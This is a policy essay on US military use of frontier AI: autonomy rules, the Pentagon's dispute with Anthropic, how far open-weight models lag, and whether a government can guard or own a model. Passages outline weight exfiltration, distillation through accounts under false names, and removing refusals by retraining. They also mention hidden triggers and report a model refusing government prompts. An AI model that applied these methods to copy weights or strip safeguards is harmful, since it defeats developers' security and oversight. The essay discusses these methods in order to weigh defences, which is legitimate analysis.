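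The Department of Defense's *DoDD 3000.09 ("Autonomy in weapon systems")* defines an autonomous weapon as one that, once activated, can select and engage targets without further action by an operator. The directive allows such weapons but requires designs that let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", which doesn't always mean approving each shot. Senior officials must review most autonomous weapons before development and again before use. Some defensive systems, such as those that protect ships from incoming missiles, are exempt from this review because people may be too slow to respond. The directive doesn't cover cyber weapons.

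A semi-autonomous weapon, which attacks only targets that a person has selected, doesn't need the senior review. This matters for Maven because an officer who accepts a target proposed by software counts as having selected it, even after only a few seconds' thought. The directive therefore applies its strictest checks to machines that act alone, and much lighter ones to machines whose recommendations people may accept almost automatically. An update could close much of this gap by specifying what an officer must check before approving a proposed target.

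NSPM-11, the White House memorandum of June 2026, required an update by 3 September and an annual review. The update is meant to make sure autonomous weapons respect the chain of command, according to Small Wars Journal (2026). In July, Tan (2026) argued in *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* for updating the existing definitions instead of replacing them.

The September deadline has passed, but there is no confirmed report that the Pentagon has issued the update. Meanwhile, it is organising the forces that would use these weapons. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth has proposed an Autonomous Warfare Command, and an internal memo has set near-term deadlines for establishing it (Vincent 2026, *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*). The existing directive still applies, but it would be sensible to finish the updated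 rules before the new command establishes its practices.

### A trial that could settle the argument

So far the evidence best fits the view that AI is a general-purpose technology. The clearest benefits come from using it for ordinary work and for combining data, not from having a model that rivals lack. But adoption has been faster than that view predicts. About 80,000 people in the department used generative AI at the start of Trump's second term, and about 1.7 million had used GenAI.mil by the summer of 2026.

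People who compare models to strategic weapons can cite the speed of Maven and the DASH tools, but not yet a case where a model changed who won. The war with Iran doesn't provide one, because US forces were already far stronger than Iran's.

Critics who think that treating language models as strategic weapons adds to the danger have good evidence that models give unstable advice in a crisis and that some become more aggressive under pressure, but much less evidence that this advice has reached anyone who decides whether to use force.

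A trial could test all three views at once. Experienced staffs would plan the same operations with a frontier model, an ordinary open-weight model or no model, then test their plans in a simulation against a live opposing team. Judges who didn't know which group had produced a plan would count its errors. The organisers would also insert serious mistakes into some of the models' advice, such as a hospital labelled as a barracks, and set a tight deadline for half of the exercises. If planning without a model succeeded half the time, the trial would need about 93 independent exercises in each group for an 80% chance of detecting an improvement to 70%.

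If staffs using the frontier model won far more often than staffs using the ordinary model, a lead in models would matter as much as comparing them to weapons implies. If both groups did about equally well and beat the staffs without a model, wide use would matter more than having the best model. If officers under a deadline approved the hospital as a target, the Pentagon would have a strong reason to slow down, no matter how many exercises their staffs won.

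## Whether a government can own, guard and deny a frontier model

The United States owns its nuclear warheads, keeps them under armed guard and has tried for eighty years to stop other countries from building their own. People who compare frontier models to strategic weapons want governments to do at least some of this with the models. Those who see AI as a general-purpose technology doubt that it would work or be worth doing. However dangerous a model is, controls designed for weapons will fail if a rival can copy it or match it within months.

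### How long a lead lasts

Sebastian Raschka, an AI researcher, calculated in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* on 3 December 2026 that the best open-weight model, Kimi K3.1 Pro from the Chinese company Moonshot, was about three months behind the best closed models available to the public. The best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, was about six months behind.

Other measures mostly give a longer lag, though all are under a year. Epoch AI found an average lag of four months since January 2026 on its index of general ability. In cybersecurity the lag was six to seven months in October, according to Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*. An analysis of 17 benchmarks, *How far behind are open models?*, found a lag of four to six months on tests with public questions and eight to ten months on tests with private ones. Developers can tune a model to questions they have seen, so the private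 tests are probably the better guide.

The United States tested its first atomic bomb on 16 July 1945, and the Soviet Union followed on 29 August 1949, just over 49 months later. That gap is about 16 times Raschka's and more than seven times Epoch AI's for cybersecurity. Even a four-year monopoly had limited value, since it did not stop the Soviet Union from blockading West Berlin for nearly 11 months.

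A month's lead matters more in AI, though, because the technology moves faster. AISI estimated in February 2026 that the length of the cyber tasks models can complete was doubling every 4.7 months. If that continues, a lead of six and a half months means handling tasks about 2.6 times as long (2^(6.5/4.7)). That would help an attacker or a defender, but it would be a far smaller advantage than being the only country with nuclear weapons.

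The Soviet Union needed those four years even though its spies had obtained a detailed description of the American plutonium bomb. Its engineers still had to find uranium, build a reactor and produce the plutonium. By contrast, anyone with enough chips can run an open-weight model on the day its developer releases it.

A lead also has no military value until soldiers and analysts can use the better model. OpenAI released o3 in April 2025, and staff at the weapons laboratories were using it on Venado in August, about four months later. The lead that counts is therefore roughly

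usable lead = open-weight lag + rival's delay − own delay

Suppose a rival needs one month to put a new open-weight model into service and the United States needs four to do the same with a closed one. If open models lag closed ones by three months, the usable American lead is zero (3 + 1 − 4). In cybersecurity, the usable lead is about three and a half months. Cutting the American delay from four months to one would add three months to either lead without any added secrecy.

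The delay on most military networks may be worse than at Los Alamos. One official, who pays for Claude at home, told Vincent that 20 minutes of work at home produced as much as four hours on government systems. The official blamed GenAI.mil, which didn't let users build agents or connect the model to their email. This is one anonymous person's estimate, but the White House acknowledged the gap in NSPM-11 and ordered agencies to change their purchasing so that national security staff could get the models the public already had.

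Washington also can't deny China a model that a Chinese company built. It could ask American companies to keep their best models private for longer, as Anthropic did with Claude Mythos Preview, to give defenders more time to fix their software. This delay helps only while public models are too weak to do the same harm, and in cybersecurity some are already strong enough. Epoch AI reported on 29 October that GLM 5.3, a Chinese open-weight model, had turned security fixes for six Firefox releases into working attacks before the fixes reached users, at roughly $1,000 per release.

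### Stealing a model and copying its answers

A model's weights are stored as computer files. A trillion parameters, at one byte each, take up about a terabyte, which fits on a drive the size of a matchbox. A thief could copy them over a connection of one gigabit a second in a little over two hours. To get access, the thief might recruit an employee, break into the developer's network, or attack a cloud company that runs the model for customers.

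One good defence is to limit how much data can leave the data centre. Suppose the model there writes ten billion tokens a day. At about four bytes each, its answers come to 40 gigabytes. If the outgoing connection can carry no more than that each day, copying a terabyte of weights would take at least 25 days, even if customers received no answers, and somebody would notice. Developers can also keep the weights encrypted outside the processors that use them and require two people to approve any access.

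Distillation gets around all of these defences, because the copier never touches the weights. It works roughly like this:

1. The copier opens many accounts, often under false names.
2. It sends the model questions that cover the skills it wants, and saves the answers.
3. It trains its own model to give the same answers.

At $10 per million tokens, a million answers of 2,000 tokens each would cost $20,000, a trivial sum for an AI company. Training on them produces only a partial copy, and the copier needs a decent model to start from. The developer can look for groups of accounts that ask suspiciously similar questions, and can hide the model's intermediate reasoning, which is especially useful for training. The only complete defence is to stop selling answers, which would leave the developer without a business.

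The partnerships that NSPM-11 required by 3 October 2026 are meant to help "willing" companies resist these threats. The White House suggested that agencies share intelligence about attackers, help vet employees, test companies' defences in joint exercises and improve security at data centres. Agencies could also do security research that companies can't do alone.

There is no confirmed public account of which companies have joined or what has changed since. In August, *As AI models break free, White House works with firms* (Tucker, 2026) reported that the White House and AI companies were working on undisclosed safety measures, and that lawmakers had attacked the administration's strategy as "ad-hoc". Publishing how many companies take part and whether outside testers managed to steal anything would not help thieves, although publishing the details of a company's defences would.

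Stassis (2026) reported in *AI companies have a responsibility to safeguard models against exploitation* that Emil Michael, the Pentagon's technology chief, has expressed concern about "cyber weapons" such as Anthropic's Mythos. But Michael put the responsibility for being careful on the companies that make them. That is odd if "weapon" is meant literally, because the Pentagon requires missile manufacturers to meet security rules rather than letting them decide how well to guard their designs. It could do the same with AI companies that want its business, without owning any of them.

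### Safeguards in a model anyone can download

A developer that publishes its model's weights can't guard them, but it can limit what the model knows. The Next Web reported in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* that Moonshot had removed cyberattack material from the model's training. This lowered the model's score on a hacking test from 90.5% to 81%, still above its predecessor's 33%.

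The removal therefore cancelled only about a sixth of the improvement (9.5 of 57.5 points), probably because breaking into software depends mostly on understanding software, and no company wants to sell a model that doesn't understand it. Removing dangerous material may work better in biology, where the most dangerous details are less useful for ordinary work.

Moonshot's removal of training material should at least be harder to reverse than a model's refusals. Anyone who has the weights can train a model to stop refusing, and the developer can't intervene. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* describes a test by SaferAI, a safety non-profit, in which the Chinese model GLM-5.2 refused none of the offensive cyber tasks or potentially dangerous biology tasks. To undo Moonshot's removal, someone would have to gather the missing material and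 train the model on it, which a state's hackers could do but many criminals probably couldn't.

### The dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon

Ownership became a practical question in 2026, when the Pentagon fell out with Anthropic, whose Claude was the model it used most on classified networks. US defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). Anthropic gave the Pentagon looser terms than it gave the public, allowing uses such as foreign intelligence analysis and offensive cyber operations, but it prohibited two uses, mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. These limits existed only in the contract. Anthropic couldn't see how the Pentagon used Claude and had no technical way to enforce the limits.

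In autumn 2025 the two sides discussed putting Claude on GenAI.mil, and the Pentagon asked Anthropic to accept "all lawful uses". The company dropped most of its remaining restrictions but kept those two. On 24 February 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave it three days to agree. He said that if it refused, he would designate it a supply-chain risk and cut it off from government work. He said he might instead obtain Claude without restrictions under the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that lets the government make companies accept defence orders. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, refused on 26 February.

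The next day President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products, with a six-month transition for departments such as the Pentagon. Hegseth announced that no military contractor could do any business with the company, including non-military work. The NNSA, which had been testing Claude for nuclear risks since 2024, issued stop-work orders.

On 3 March Hegseth formalized the designation under two laws. One lets the Pentagon exclude a supplier from sensitive systems because of the risk that "an adversary may sabotage" them. The other is the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018. The next day, Michael emailed Amodei about a possible new contract and wrote, "I think we are very close here." They didn't reach an agreement, and Anthropic sued on 9 March. It filed in two courts because challenges under the 2018 act go directly to the federal appeals court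 in Washington.

That court refused in April to suspend the designation while it considered the case. The judges weighed a "relatively contained risk of financial harm" to one company against interfering with military purchasing during a war, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*.

In California, Judge Rita Lin had already temporarily blocked the other designation. On 27 August she ruled for Anthropic on most of its claims. She found that the government had unlawfully punished the company for criticising it, had given it no chance to respond, and had no power to ban contractors from unrelated business. But she wrote that the Pentagon was free to choose another supplier.

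Michael had warned that Anthropic might disable or alter Claude during an operation. According to the California ruling, Anthropic presented evidence that it can't, which the government didn't rebut. A deployed model is a fixed copy, and changing it means delivering a new model, which the Pentagon and its cloud suppliers test before use. The government conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" AI model and argued instead that it couldn't trust the company.

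The Washington court disagreed about the law on 25 September, when it upheld the designation under the 2018 act by two votes to one, with Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissenting. Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026) reported that the majority thought the designation reasonable and rejected the claim of retaliation. Judge Gregory Katsas warned that "overly constrained AI models shutting down unexpectedly" could cause operations to fail.

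A model that nobody can switch off remotely can still refuse a request because of its training, so Lin's findings don't remove the worry. In 2025 Claude refused some prompts from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, which was using the commercial version. But the Pentagon can test for refusals. If a model answers 3,000 realistic requests without refusing any, testers can be about 95% confident that it would refuse fewer than one in 1,000 requests of the same kind. Testing can't rule out a hidden trigger, whichever supplier made the model.

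The two rulings can both stand because they concern different laws. The Pentagon may exclude Claude from its own supply chain under the 2018 act. Unless a higher court overturns it, Lin's ruling stops agencies from carrying out the wider ban.

On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, arguing that the decision gives the defence secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors (Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*, 2026). In *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, Morse (2026) counted three major cases since 2018 in which the full court had reversed rulings that favoured the executive, and thought it would probably agree to rehear this one. The petition was still pending when Morse wrote on 20 November, and no decision has been confirmed since.

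### How the Pentagon changed suppliers

The Pentagon didn't wait for the courts before it began removing Anthropic's products. Early in March its chief information officer gave departments 180 days, until about 1 September, to remove them. On 10 September Michael said that about 90% of the classified work had moved to other suppliers, and that the work on Maven had moved months earlier. By early October the Pentagon had stopped using Anthropic's tools, according to *El Pentágono deja de utilizar las herramientas de IA de Anthropic* (2026), a BBC report carried by Prensa Libre.

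The change took about seven months, more than twice Raschka's gap between open and closed models. *Palantir affirme que le Pentagone n'utilise plus les modèles d'Anthropic* (Belfiore, 2026) reports that Shyam Sankar, the technology chief of Palantir, which makes Maven, said the change hadn't hampered operations. Michael said Maven's users liked newer versions of ChatGPT "a lot better" than Claude and found Grok much faster. Both men had an interest in saying so, and neither published measurements. Still, the Pentagon was fighting a war with Iran during part of this period, and a serious failure would have been hard to hide completely.

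Michael sensibly called it a mistake to have relied on a single model, since any supplier, not just Anthropic, can fall behind. If the Pentagon really can replace a supplier in seven months without losing much, which no country could do with its nuclear arsenal, it has less reason to own a supplier.

### Who decides what a model may do

Hegseth accused Anthropic of wanting "veto power" over military operations. The principle behind his complaint is strong, because voters can remove a government and courts and Congress can restrain it, but nobody elects the managers of an AI company. Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, argued that Lin gave too little weight to the uncertainty commanders face when an essential supplier reserves control over lawful uses. As an example, Michael said that in December 2025 Anthropic's leaders had told the Pentagon it would have to call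 them in real time to get an exception to one of the limits. If that is accurate, it would be a bad arrangement during a missile attack.

Anthropic made a different argument for each of the two uses. It objected to lethal autonomous warfare because it thought Claude wasn't reliable enough. A manufacturer usually knows its product's faults better than the buyer does, and an aircraft maker can warn that a wing will fail above a certain speed without usurping the air force's authority. But a company that objects on grounds of reliability should provide test results, and it should drop the objection when a better model passes the tests. The Pentagon could also reasonably decide to accept a known risk in an emergency.

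The objection to mass surveillance was partly moral. Amodei thought AI made possible kinds of surveillance that existing law "was not written to address". For example, an agency might lawfully obtain separate records about millions of people, then use a model to combine each person's records. Restricting the agency to "all lawful uses" is a weaker safeguard than it sounds, because officials would interpret the law themselves, often in secret. The most democratic remedy is for Congress to update the law. Until then, a company can decline to sell for uses it thinks are wrong, as people and companies do in other trades.

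The two sides agree more than their language suggests. Amodei wrote that the Pentagon, "not private companies, makes military decisions", and offered to help it move to another supplier. Thayer accepts that a company may decline the government's business. Few people dispute that the Pentagon may buy elsewhere. The hard question is whether it may also penalise a company for its terms. A government that can do so has some of an owner's control without paying for the company. Law360's *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban* reports Anthropic's warning that any American company could face punishment for refusing the Pentagon's demands.

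The argument for leaving decisions to elected governments gets stronger as the number of suppliers falls. A government refused by one of ten companies selling equally good models can buy from another with little inconvenience. But if only one company has a model that can defend the country's networks, its refusal has nearly the same effect as a national policy, even though voters had no say in it.

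### The termination clause and the White House Accord

NSPM-11 made the Pentagon's position a general rule. As far as the law permits, agencies must end contracts with companies that have "repeatedly demonstrated a pattern of conduct" inconsistent with the memorandum's policies. This applies to subcontractors too. One of those policies is that suppliers must not be able to prevent the military from using an AI system. An agency can end a contract for default, if the supplier broke its terms, or for convenience, which requires no fault. A supplier that defaults may owe the cost of its replacement.

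The clause leaves room for argument, since a single refusal is hardly a repeated pattern, and a contractual limit may not give a company the "capability" to prevent a use if the company has no technical means of enforcing it. The clause also can't apply to a company that turns down the contract. Its main effect may be to make companies that already earn a lot from the government think carefully before adding a new restriction.

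Agency heads can grant exceptions of up to a year for needs such as testing or urgent operations, but must report each exception to two of the president's advisers within 30 days. Breaking Defense noted that an exception would allow the NSA to keep using Claude Mythos. The government was therefore excluding Anthropic as a security risk while relying on it for some of its most sensitive cyber work. That reliance weakens the claim that the company can't be trusted, and shows how much bargaining power the maker of an unusually good model can have.

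The White House has taken a gentler approach to safety inside the companies. On 29 September Trump and AI companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary commitments. Reuters reported on 3 December, in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December. Minimum standards for their internal controls are due by 31 January 2027.

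This means the companies will hire auditors a month before the standards are due. The gap may reflect how long auditors need to prepare, but a company could also use it to choose a lenient auditor. The Accord will help guard models only if the standards cover theft of the weights and auditors are allowed to try to steal them. Because the Accord is voluntary, the main penalty for a bad audit result would be embarrassment, unless agencies make a good result a condition of their contracts.

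### Contracts, in-house models and state ownership

A government that wants more control over its models has several options, which differ in what they do about use, theft and rivals.

| Option | Control over use | Keeping up with the frontier | Guarding and denial |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contracts with several suppliers | Good, unless they all refuse the same use | Best | Depends on the security terms |
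| In-house models built on open weights | Nearly complete | Months behind from the start | Can protect secret additions, but rivals can download the same base |
| Compulsion under the Defense Production Act | Strong on paper, untested | Good until staff leave | No direct effect |
| State ownership of a developer | Complete, within the law | Doubtful | Could improve guarding, but rivals would still be only months behind |

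Having several suppliers protects the Pentagon best when they decide independently. If each of three companies independently has a 10% chance of withdrawing in a given year, the chance that all three do is one in 1,000. But the companies hire from the same small group of researchers, who often share the same concerns. Employees of OpenAI and Google, acting in a personal capacity, filed a brief supporting Anthropic in the Washington case. If their employers adopted Anthropic's limits, the Pentagon would have no supplier for the work those limits rule out, even with several contracts in place.

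An agency could then fall back on an open-weight model and train it further on its own data. The strongest one is Chinese, which makes it a poor starting point for a defence ministry worried about sabotage. Amazon's Ergo avoids that problem but was about six months behind in December, and adapting it would take more time. A model from six months ago is adequate for most office and intelligence work, but it may not be when attackers and defenders are competing in cyberspace.

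Hegseth's threat to use the Defense Production Act is the closest the government has come to taking control of a frontier model. Ordering a company to deliver an existing model resembles an ordinary defence order, but forcing it to retrain the model to do something its staff consider wrong would be much more contentious, and no court has decided whether the law allows it. Officials would also struggle to make unwilling researchers do good work, or to tell whether the work was good.

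State ownership would give the government the most control, and would make some sense if one company were years ahead of the others. At present, the government would have to buy or seize a company, and would then face the same staffing and funding problems as it would in training its own model. If it stopped selling the model, rivals could no longer distil it, but they could still use open-weight models a few months behind. Ownership would also remove a supplier's ability to refuse, which some people would see as a benefit and others as the loss of a useful check.

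The government can put off deciding about ownership, since it could still take over a developer in 2028 if models became far more dangerous or one company pulled far ahead. Binding security rules are more urgent, because nobody can take back weights that a thief copied in 2026. These rules are worth having even if models never become decisive weapons.

Better contracts would remove much of the remaining case for ownership. Since the Pentagon needed about seven months to replace Claude, each contract could guarantee at least a year's continued use of an installed model after either side ends the agreement. Before signing, the supplier would state its limits on use and provide the test results behind any claim that a use is unsafe. The Pentagon would then learn of any limits it objected to before it depended on the model.

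### What would settle the question

To test whether denial is feasible, the Pentagon could measure how far open-weight models lag behind closed ones on its own secret tasks instead of public benchmarks, and record how long each new model takes to reach Pentagon users. If closed models stayed two or three years ahead on the most important tasks, and troops received them within weeks, keeping them from rivals would start to look realistic. If open-weight models kept catching up within a few months, the government would do better to get new models to its own users faster.

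Testing how well models are guarded would be harder to arrange, but the NSA has the skills for it. Its staff could try to steal a decoy file the size of a frontier model from each major developer, using the methods of a foreign intelligence service, and publish only how many attempts succeeded. If companies kept failing after a year of serious help, the case for moving the most dangerous models into government facilities would be much stronger, though those facilities would have to pass the same test first.

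The Pentagon could use work it has already done to help judge whether the government needs its own model. It could compare Maven's errors and delays before and after the change of model, and let inspectors with security clearances check the figures. If performance barely changed, contracts are probably enough. If it fell sharply, or if every leading company refused the same lawful and important use, the government would have good reason to want a capable model of its own.
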